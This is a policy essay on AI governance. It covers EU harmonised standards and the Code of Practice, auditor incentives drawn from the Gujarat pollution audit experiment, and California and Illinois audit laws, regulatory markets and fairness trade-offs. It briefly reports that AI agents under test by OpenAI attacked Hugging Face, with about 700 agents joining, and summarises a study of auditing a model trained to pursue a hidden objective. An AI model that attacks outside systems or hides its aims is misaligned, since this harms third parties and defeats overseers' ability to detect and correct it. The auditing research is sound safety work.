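The European Union wrote its purposes into the AI Act, but left technical standards bodies to work out the details of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements cover data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and quality management.

These bodies do so by writing harmonised standards. The Commission requests these standards. For the AI Act, it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are Europe's national standards organisations. They had set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) for AI in June 2021. National bodies appoint experts, who draft each standard by consensus. The draft then goes out for public comment, and the national bodies vote on it. If the Commission finds that the final text meets the Act's requirements, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After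 that, the law presumes that a firm following the standard complies with the part of the Act that the standard covers.

Firms may satisfy the law in other ways, but following the standard is the easiest, so most will probably do that. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), providers of most high-risk systems can check their own compliance. In those cases no outside body examines the product before sale, so the wording of the standard matters a great deal.

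Some of that wording requires value judgments. Suppose a hiring tool assesses 900 men and 100 women, and judges 95% of the men and 85% of the women correctly. Its overall accuracy is (855 + 85) / 1,000, or 94%. It would pass a standard that required 90% accuracy overall and fail one that required 90% for each group. An engineer can calculate accuracy either way, but someone has to decide which standard is "appropriate", the word the Act uses.

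JTC 21 could avoid that decision by telling firms to choose a measure, justify it and keep records. But under the checklist the Commission uses to review standards, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should include tests that others can reproduce. It should also avoid interpreting the law, and a committee probably could not make "appropriate accuracy" testable without interpreting that phrase.

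The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, could satisfy the AI Act's duty on quality management, but decided against it because the standard defined risk differently and had a different overall objective. International management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, usually the organisation's own, while the Act defines it by the likelihood and severity of harm. A biased hiring tool that never got its maker into trouble might be a small risk under the first definition and a serious one under the second.

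### Who sits on JTC 21?

In *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of JTC 21. Of these, 54 came from companies and 24 from consultancies, together 55%. According to Euronews (2025), civil society made up 9%, and Microsoft and IBM had four members each.

The European Commission gave a different count in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may be closer than they look, because some consultants may have described themselves as independent. If just seven of the 24 had done so, the 65 members from outside business would have become 72 of 143, a bare majority. The questionnaire's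 results also depend on who chose to answer.

Outsiders can't settle this, because the official list gives the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. Even a headcount by employer would not measure influence, since an engineer whose company pays for a year of meetings can do far more than a volunteer who attends twice. However, the organisation for small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the group on inclusiveness.

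The EU pays for some of this balance. Its grants for all standards work, including AI, average €1.37 million a year for the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC. This fits the method McCubbins, Noll and Weingast describe, because the grants help the groups the EU wants to protect take part in the decision.

### Objections to the process, and the Commission's replies

The legal objection rests on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and relied on the Commission's detailed monitoring of how standards bodies write them. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to such standards, because people should be able to read the law for free. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the drafting should be open too. It wants the Commission to publish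 experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and ensure balanced membership.

The European Commission (2025) at first told the group that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC wrote or how they wrote it, and that it could only accept or reject the result. After the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025, the Commission accepted that it had to monitor the work in detail. Seven of its officials are registered as non-voting observers on JTC 21, and a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025.

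The Commission did not accept the rest. A draft standard has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, so the Commission argued that the 2024 judgment does not apply to drafts or minutes. It added that releasing them would hurt CEN and CENELEC commercially, since they sell standards. It also argued that if JTC 21 adopted the conflict-of-interest rules that bind the Commission's own expert groups, AI companies could not take part and the committee would lose expertise it needs.

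The need for expertise is a strong argument against excluding companies, but it doesn't justify withholding their names. Publishing experts' employers would not give away any text that CEN and CENELEC sell. Yet under the two bodies' code of conduct, participants who pass on information from meetings are not to reveal who took part or whom they work for. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that all ongoing projects are confidential.

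Making every meeting public would not answer the democratic objection that nobody elected these experts. The Commission replies that anyone may comment on a draft, and that the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a standard that falls short of the law. But a formal objection is possible only after the standard is in force, when firms may have built their products around it.

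In April 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, called for a meeting on whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from standards bodies (Anjinho, 2026). In November she asked it to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). An Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission to act, but the legislature can change the rules for standards bodies itself. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), a joint proposal by BEUC and ANEC, would amend the EU's regulation on standards to set out the principles and limits of harmonised standards. Legislators could then settle the most important value choices in the statute and leave measurement to the engineers.

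### Why the standards came late

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

Writing the standards was unusually hard. The Commission sent its first request before legislators had finished the Act, and later had to amend the request. Harmonised standards had not previously dealt so directly with fundamental rights, and the international standard on quality management turned out to be unsuitable. When officials reviewed the drafts in early 2025, they found problems with the level of detail, the scope and how the standards fitted together. The experts, who work by consensus, then had to agree on how to fix them.

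Firms that would rather comply later also have an incentive to delay standards, because the missing standards helped to postpone the law. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested that some companies might be deliberately slowing the work of AI standards bodies. Nobody else in the study raised this, and the ordinary difficulties are enough to explain the delay.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that many businesses could not realistically meet the August 2026 deadline without final standards and guidance. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set out to amend the Act in November 2025. The final regulation came into force in July 2026, days before the original deadline. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the length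 of each postponement:

| High-risk systems | Old date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in sensitive areas, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Built into regulated products, such as lifts, toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The Commission had proposed that the duties start once it judged that standards or other support were ready, and no later than the new dates. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. That was probably wise, because a start date that depends on the standards rewards anyone who can delay them. The legislature could still postpone the fixed dates again, and a second postponement is easier to imagine after the first.

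If the standards prove inadequate, the Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications." In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so, though it would reconsider if it found the finished standards deficient, and it might issue guidance in the meantime. A credible threat to write the specifications itself would give JTC 21 a reason to hurry, but the threat is credible only if the Commission has enough engineers to do the work.

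The Commission announced the first harmonised standard on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management, so a firm that follows it benefits from the presumption for that duty alone. The standard concerns how a company organises its work and does not settle how accurate or fair a hiring tool has to be. JTC 21 was still developing the other standards that October. In December 2026, a year before the first high-risk duties apply, a firm could therefore be sure it had the right management system without knowing whether its product was good enough.

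### The Code of Practice

The EU used a quicker process for general-purpose models. The AI Act required the Commission's AI Office to encourage a Code of Practice showing developers how to meet their duties. Nearly 1,000 participants joined, including developers, academics, civil society groups and public authorities. Independent experts chaired four working groups, wrote the text and revised it in response to comments.

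Work on the Code began on 30 September 2024. The chairs published three drafts, missed a deadline in May 2025, and finished on 10 July 2025. That took just over nine months, while the first harmonised standard took 41 months from the Commission's request. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the standard, because the Code applies to far fewer companies and its chairs could settle disputed points without consensus.

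Because the drafts were public, outsiders could follow the value judgments as the chairs made them. Under the final Code, developers of the most powerful models must assess four specified risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Earlier drafts also listed large-scale discrimination, but the chairs moved it to a group of risks that developers need only consider, and civil society groups objected. But publishing the drafts did not give everyone equal influence. Major developers had their own workshops with the chairs, which critics saw as privileged access.

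Companies may choose whether to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta still has to obey the Act but must show compliance by other means.

The Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. European Parliament Research points out that only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance, and that the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026. A company could therefore, in principle, follow the Code fully and still lose a case under the Act. The Commission and the courts keep the final decision, which is useful if the chairs got something wrong, but developers have less certainty than a hiring-software firm will have once JTC 21 finishes its work.

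## Can auditors and private regulators be made to serve the public?

Private auditors usually check whether a developer follows a standard or code of practice. In most AI schemes so far, the company being audited chooses and pays its auditor.

Suppose a developer pays an auditor $100,000 a year and would normally keep it for another five years. If the auditor reports a serious violation, there is a 60% chance that the developer will switch to another auditor, so an honest report costs the auditor an average of 0.6 × $500,000, or $300,000. A false report of compliance would cost it $1 million in fines and lost reputation if discovered. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the average cost is only $50,000, so the auditor does better financially by lying. The chance of discovery would have to exceed 30% for honesty to be more profitable. But if the developer had no say over who audits it next,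 an honest report would cost the auditor nothing, and a 5% chance of discovery would be enough to make honesty more profitable.

Letting companies choose their auditors can bias audits even when every auditor is honest. Suppose five auditors would test the same hiring tool in five defensible ways and get selection ratios of 0.74, 0.76, 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82. An employer that asks about methods before signing can pick one of the last two auditors and meet the four-fifths rule. The other three lose the work, so after a few years most of the auditors still in business will use lenient methods, which they may sincerely believe in.

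### Auditing chimneys in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from pollution control. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many industrial plants to get a yearly environmental audit. The plants hired and paid the auditors, who measured their emissions and sent the readings to the state's pollution control board. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the board, that changed the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The rest kept the old system.

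The board randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the first group and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then returned to a random sample of the plants and measured the same pollutants at the same chimneys, a step known as a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but back-checks found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

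A separate survey at the end of the experiment found that plants in the first group also polluted less, with emissions lower by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread between plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, which makes sense because the board seldom punished anyone else. In another experiment in Gujarat, the same economists arranged extra inspections at some plants, but average emissions hardly fell. The extra inspections mostly found violations too small for the board to act on.

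The experiment tested random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks only as a package, so nobody can say how much each contributed. A government that adopted only the cheapest part could not count on the same result.

### Which parts would work for AI?

AI auditors face much the same pressure as Gujarat's auditors did. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Unlike in Gujarat, a handful of companies make up the entire market for testing the most advanced models, so an auditor that offends one of them could lose a large part of its possible income.

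Paying auditors centrally looks easy. Illinois and New York already charge large developers for the cost of running their AI laws, and could collect auditors' fees in the same way. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would both accredit and fund evaluators. The fund would have to cover computing as well as salaries. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation of the attack used about $400,000 of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI gave for free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Despite this support, METR reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack, a finding that reflected poorly on OpenAI. But a company that gives free access for one investigation could presumably refuse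 it for the next.

Random assignment is harder for AI because there are few qualified evaluators. Even a draw between three organisations, though, would stop a developer from dismissing the one it disliked, which is the main purpose of random assignment. Access is a bigger difference. An auditor in Gujarat only needed to reach the chimney, whereas an AI evaluator may need unreleased models, training records and staff interviews, all of which the developer controls.

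Above all, AI lacks an agreed measurement. Gujarat's limit for particulate matter was 150 milligrams per cubic metre of gas, and two competent engineers measuring at the same chimney should get roughly the same reading. Suppose a law forbids releasing any model that can complete more than half of a set of cyberattack tasks, and a model has a 20% chance of success per attempt on each task. An auditor who allows three attempts per task should find that the model completes about 49% of them (1 − 0.8³), and one who allows four should find about 59% (1 − 0.8⁴). The first auditor would pass the model and the second would fail it, though neither had made a mistake.

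Back-checks can't work properly under those conditions, because a regulator that sees 49% and 59% can't tell a lenient auditor from a careful one who used another method. If the regulator docked the auditor's pay for the difference anyway, auditors would learn to guess what the back-checker would do. The regulator therefore has to specify the procedure, including the number of attempts, before back-checks begin.

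Some parts of an AI audit already have clear answers. A second team can check whether a developer ran the tests it described, or time a drill in which the company shuts down every copy of a model. A regulator can also test the auditors themselves by planting a fault, which may be easier to find than a natural one but has a known answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but not examine its workings or training data, failed. An honest auditor with too little access might well have passed the model.

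### What California has passed

Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, as saying that industry cannot be left to "simply grade its own homework". Under both laws, however, a company can still choose its own auditor.

Her law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell an audit of a company's compliance with California law on AI without registering. A registered auditor must turn down work if it has an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it may not review its own earlier work. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry. The legislature weakened one rule before passing the law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026)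 shows that an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends.

The other law, SB 813, creates a more select and voluntary tier of auditors called independent verification organizations (IVOs), which the state designates as experts in assessing AI risks. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but not on terms that depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but not the $300,000 in the earlier example, which came from the hope of being rehired. The state could still address that problem, because the law requires officials to consider whether financial relationships affect an IVO's judgment, and they might require companies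 to change auditors every few years.

Companies do not have to hire an IVO, but SB 813 gives them a reason to by making an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm that an AI system caused. An audit is therefore useful to a developer that expects to be sued, but mainly if it is favourable.

The law also leaves measurement to the auditors. Each IVO proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies, and the state decides whether they are good enough. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed an earlier version, in which a new state commission would have developed standards for assessing AI. The legislature dropped the commission. BSA, a software industry group, had objected that the bill could favour particular methods and benchmarks before the field was ready. That worry is reasonable when evaluators change their methods every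 few months. But if every IVO has its own method, companies can shop among them, as in the example of the five hiring audits.

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought forward their deadlines. Summaries of the new dates don't all agree, and one on Mondaq (2026) says in one place that the state must open the auditor registry by 1 May 2027 and in another that it has until 1 December. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) shows that December is right. The May deadline is for the IVO criteria:

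| Task | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish criteria for IVOs (SB 813) | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Set up the auditor registry (AB 1405) | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |

The order does not change when the ban on unregistered auditing takes effect, so for 13 months the registry can exist without anyone being required to register.

### What California might do next

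The same order asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on tougher measures, including placing IVOs inside the largest developers' offices and having them verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies now write themselves. The state consulted four outside experts, among them Gillian Hadfield, whose work on incomplete contracts was discussed earlier and who helped invent the regulatory markets described below.

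The resulting report comes much closer to the Gujarat system. The state would set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026) explains that licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures and send regulators their unredacted findings. CalMatters adds that the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or technical competence, and that the state should "consider" assigning auditors to companies itself.

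That last recommendation matters most for the auditors' incentives, and it is the most tentative. The report also suggests a surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing service called CalCompute, so it seems to assume that companies will keep paying auditors directly. But a state that can collect a surcharge could collect the whole fee and pass it on to the auditors, an arrangement close to Gujarat's central fund.

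Even with state standards, two independent verification organizations could write different tests for the same requirement. The state would need to run both tests on the same model from time to time and compare the results, but CalMatters' list of the recommendations includes no such check. None of the recommendations is law yet. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December 2026, when they returned to Sacramento.

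### Illinois, the White House and evaluators on site

Illinois made audits compulsory before California had defined its auditors. Under SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed in July 2026, developers above the same compute and revenue thresholds as in California and New York must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the auditor must have relevant expertise and be free of specified conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted version and send the report itself to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

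This deals with companies hiding bad audits, as some New York employers did under Local Law 144. It also gives the findings to someone who can act on them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). But the developer picks the auditor, so the auditor is still under pressure to be lenient. The auditor also mainly judges whether the developer obeyed the Act, which requires the developer to follow its own safety framework, however modest. A Massachusetts bill would instead require independent tests of the models themselves every four months. Ya Libnan's *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026) reports that Anthropic backed that bill and OpenAI preferred a narrower version.

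The federal government has settled for a promise that carries no penalty for ignoring it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of control: the company's own monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. An analysis on Mondaq points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what makes one independent, and does not require anyone to publish the results. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

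Reuters (2026) reported that on 3 December the companies agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees would also aim to meet by the end of January. The auditors may therefore be hired a month before there are common standards to audit against. They might usefully help to write those standards, but they would then be auditing against their own work, which AB 1405 tries to prevent in California.

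In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, and ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment. An evaluator who sits with the engineers can see a model before release and hear about worrying results informally. An outsider given a finished model for two weeks would probably miss both. But working alongside the engineers could lead the evaluator to see things as they do. Because the pledges are voluntary, each company can presumably also decide whom to let in and when to ask them to leave.

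Nuclear power shows that this danger is manageable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. It chooses and employs them, and moves them to another site after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the plant's staff. California could copy that arrangement if it required on-site IVOs. The companies have pledged to provide such access, but without public control.

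Here is how the main schemes compare with Gujarat's:

| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who checks the auditor? | Who sets the measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | The regulator, at random | Central fund | Engineers, who repeat a sample of readings | The state |
| California's 2026 laws | Company | Company | The state, which can strike it off | Each IVO proposes its own |
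| California's recommendations | Possibly the state | Probably the company | The state, which can revoke its licence | The state, with IVOs writing the tests |
| Illinois SB 315 | Company | Company | The state receives the report | The Act and the company's own framework |
| White House accord | Company | Company | The company's board committee | The companies |

### How a regulatory market works

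Some researchers would keep the private firms and the competition, and give the firms a larger job. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments should license private regulators, which would write and enforce detailed rules as well as check compliance. Clark was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. For self-driving cars, such a market might work like this:

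1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as no more than one serious crash per 10 million miles.
2. Private regulators apply for licences and have to show that their methods can achieve that outcome.
3. Every car company must buy the services of a licensed regulator. It can choose between them and switch later.
4. The private regulator decides how to reach the outcome. One might require certain sensors, while another might monitor driving data and step in when it sees near misses.
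5. The government measures the crash rates of each regulator's clients, and suspends or revokes the licence of a regulator whose clients miss the target.

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance*, argue that regulatory markets would avoid the main weaknesses of both government rules and self-regulation. Legislators know what the public wants but lack the technical knowledge to turn it into good requirements, while companies have that knowledge but do not answer to voters. In a regulatory market, elected governments would choose the goals, and private regulators would have a financial reason to invent better ways of meeting them. A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries, so a company would not need different procedures for each.

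The proposal adds another agent to the chain of delegation between the government and the company. It is worth doing only if the government can judge private regulators by their results more easily than it can judge companies directly.

California came close to using private regulators for AI. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the first version of the bill would have let the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time. Each would have submitted a plan for keeping risks acceptable, certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from those that fell short. If someone sued over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, though the plaintiff could have rebutted that presumption.

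Certification was voluntary in that version, unlike in Clark and Hadfield's proposal. Developers were supposed to seek it for the legal protection, which would have given them a strong reason to choose the cheapest certificate. Legislators later removed both the certificates and the presumption, leaving a register of experts whom nobody is required to hire.

### Which payments make private regulators careful?

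Even a compulsory market can fail if the government rewards private regulators for the wrong thing. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines this using evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when people copy whatever works best for others. In the paper's model, AI companies can develop their systems safely or cut corners on safety, and private regulators can invest in good tests or use poor ones.

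One model compared two ways a government could pay private regulators. A "bounty incentive" pays a regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour. A "vigilant incentive" pays it unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. Bounties failed in the model because companies adapt to whoever is checking them.

Suppose, for example, that careful tests catch 80% of unsafe companies and cost the regulator 2, while cheap tests catch 20% and cost nothing. The government pays the regulator 10. The company behaves safely if its regulator uses the careful tests, but otherwise cuts corners. Assume for now that the government eventually discovers every unsafe company the tests miss.

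| Payment | Careful regulator earns | Cheap regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| Vigilant | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |

Under the bounty, the careful regulator makes its company behave, so it has nothing left to catch and loses money. The cheap regulator has plenty of bad behaviour to catch and sometimes catches it, so other regulators copy it and safety gets worse. Under the vigilant incentive, the careful regulator earns four times as much as the cheap one, so other regulators copy the careful one instead.

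The vigilant incentive depends heavily on how many misses the government discovers. If it discovers only a fraction d of them, the cheap regulator earns 10 × (1 − 0.8d), which is less than the careful regulator's 8 only if d is above 25%. Raising the payment from 10 to 50 would lower that threshold to 5%, because each discovered miss would cost the regulator more. But some checking is always necessary, as with Gujarat's back-checks, and it requires a measurement that both sides accept.

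The example has another weakness. If companies behaved safely whoever was checking them, a regulator using cheap tests would earn 10 and one using careful tests would earn 8. Regulators would gradually switch to cheap tests, until enough companies noticed and began to behave unsafely again. The government could slow this by planting faults, so that even a regulator with well-behaved clients had something to find.

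Bova and colleagues' model contains no data on real regulators, so it can't be used to work out how large the payments should be. It does give governments a reason not to pay regulators a bounty for each violation they catch, which may be tempting after a scandal. California's SB 813 already forbids IVOs from accepting payment that depends on the result of an assessment, which seems to rule out bounties. A vigilant payment depends on whether the result was right, so California might have to reword SB 813 to allow it.

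### Does competition reward leniency?

The obvious objection to a regulatory market is that companies will choose lenient regulators. There is good evidence for this from vehicle emissions testing in New York State, where drivers choose which private garage tests their car. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a higher share of cars, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

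Credit rating agencies pose a similar problem. Companies that issue bonds pay the agencies to rate them, and investors rely on the ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two established agencies gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. The agencies' need to protect their reputations was evidently not enough to prevent this. The official American inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

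Clark and Hadfield reply that a private regulator needs a licence, which the government can take away if the regulator's clients do badly. A lenient regulator might therefore lose its whole business for the sake of one client, whereas a garage risks little by being lenient to gain a customer. The threat is strong if the government can see results quickly. Suppose a private regulator's clients drive 100 million miles a year and would have about 10 serious crashes at the permitted rate. If they had 30, the government would know within a year that something was wrong.

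The government has much less evidence for judging private regulators when the risks are catastrophic. Suppose one regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a lenient rival's clients have a 5% chance. After five years, the first group has a 95% chance of a clean record and the second has a 77% chance. The government would most likely see two clean records and have no grounds to revoke either licence, although one group is five times as likely to cause a disaster each year. It could instead judge the regulators on near misses and the quality of their tests. These proxies have the usual weaknesses, and assessing them takes much of the technical knowledge that the market was supposed to save the government from needing.

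Officials might also hesitate to revoke a private regulator's licence. If six developers are split evenly among three private regulators, closing one leaves two developers without a regulator and gives the remaining regulators a good deal of bargaining power. A private regulator that expects officials to hesitate has less reason to fear losing its licence. Private regulators could also be captured by the companies they regulate, as public ones can, and perhaps more easily because those companies pay them.

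A government could keep private regulators competing without letting companies choose among them. It would assign regulators to developers itself and give more work to those that did best on back-checks and planted faults. Gujarat's second year worked partly on this principle, since accurate auditors earned more. The drawback is that a company could no longer leave a regulator that was slow or needlessly expensive, which is one of the problems Clark and Hadfield hoped competition would reduce. Companies can probably keep the choice for self-driving cars, where crash figures would soon show if a regulator was lenient, but the government should choose the regulators for the most advanced AI models.

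## What should a rule aim at when the public's values conflict?

A government that chooses its private regulators well still has to tell them what to enforce, and the public may want several things that no rule can deliver together. Some disagreements are about facts. One legislator may want to restrict a chatbot because she thinks it helps people make weapons, while another thinks it tells them nothing they couldn't find in a library. A good laboratory trial might resolve their disagreement. But legislators can agree exactly how many innocent people a crime-prediction tool will flag and how many future offenders it will miss, and still disagree about whether courts should use it. No trial will settle that disagreement, because it is about values.

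One rough test of whether a dispute is about facts or values is to ask each side what finding would change its mind. If neither can name one, another study only delays the decision. Many disputes involve both, and a study can settle only the factual part.

### Why "fair" is not an instruction

COMPAS is software that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, its developer, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims were correct. The paper also showed that equal reliability made a gap like the one ProPublica found unavoidable, because the two groups reoffended at different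 rates (51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data).

Take a group in which a share p of people reoffend, known as the base rate. The tool's precision (PPV) is the share of the people it flags who go on to reoffend. Its miss rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders it fails to flag. Together these fix its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags:

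FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of reoffending of 50% and 20%, and the tool has a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20% in both. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 400 of them. Since 80% of the people it flags reoffend, it must flag 500 in all, 100 of them wrongly, which is 20% of the 500 who do not reoffend. In the second group, it flags 160 of the 200 reoffenders and wrongly flags 40 of the other 800, or 5%. A person who does not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

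The developer can remove that gap, but only by opening another one:

| What the developer equalises | Precision (first / second group) | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and miss rate | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 20% / 5% | 50% / 20% |
| Miss rate and false-positive rate | 80% / 50% | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% | 50% / 32% |
| Precision and false-positive rate | 80% / 80% | 80% / 20% | 5% / 5% | 12.5% / 20% |

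In the second row, half of the people flagged in the second group would not have reoffended. In the third row, the tool misses 400 of the first group's 500 reoffenders.

Kleinberg and colleagues (2016) proved a similar result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* for tools that give a score rather than a yes or no. If a given score means the same risk in both groups, the groups' average scores cannot match both among reoffenders and among non-reoffenders, unless the base rates are equal or the tool predicts perfectly. Better software does help. In the example, raising precision to 95% would cut the false-positive rates to about 4% and 1%. Better data might help too, since recorded reoffending depends partly on whom the police arrest. But as long as base rates really differ and the tool makes mistakes, somebody has to choose which measure of fairness to give up.

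The same table can describe a hiring tool, where "flagged" means recommended for interview and the base rate is the share of applicants who would do the job well. The tool in the first row recommends 50% of the first group and 20% of the second. Its selection ratio is therefore 40%, half the 80% that the four-fifths rule requires, even though its precision and miss rate are the same for both groups. To comply, the developer would have to recommend more weak candidates from the second group or pass over good ones from the first.

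A law that only requires "fairness" leaves all this to the developer or, in Europe, to a standards committee. It needs to specify at least which measure to use, which groups to compare, and how large a gap is acceptable. Legislators also have to decide which mistake is worse. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. Legislators can't get that ratio from data alone, because it depends on what an innocent person's freedom is worth. Using one definition of fairness for every high-risk system would be a mistake, because the right definition can reasonably differ between uses. Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates may suit jobs and university admissions but are hard to justify for predicting crime.

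### Privacy against bias testing

Whichever measure the law picks, a firm can calculate it only if it knows which group each person belongs to. European data protection law tightly restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so an employer can compare men with women far more easily than it can compare ethnic groups.

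The AI Act originally made an exception that let suppliers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to firms that use high-risk systems, and to suppliers and users of other AI. Firms must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must secure the sensitive data, limit its reuse, record why they needed it and keep it from other parties. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

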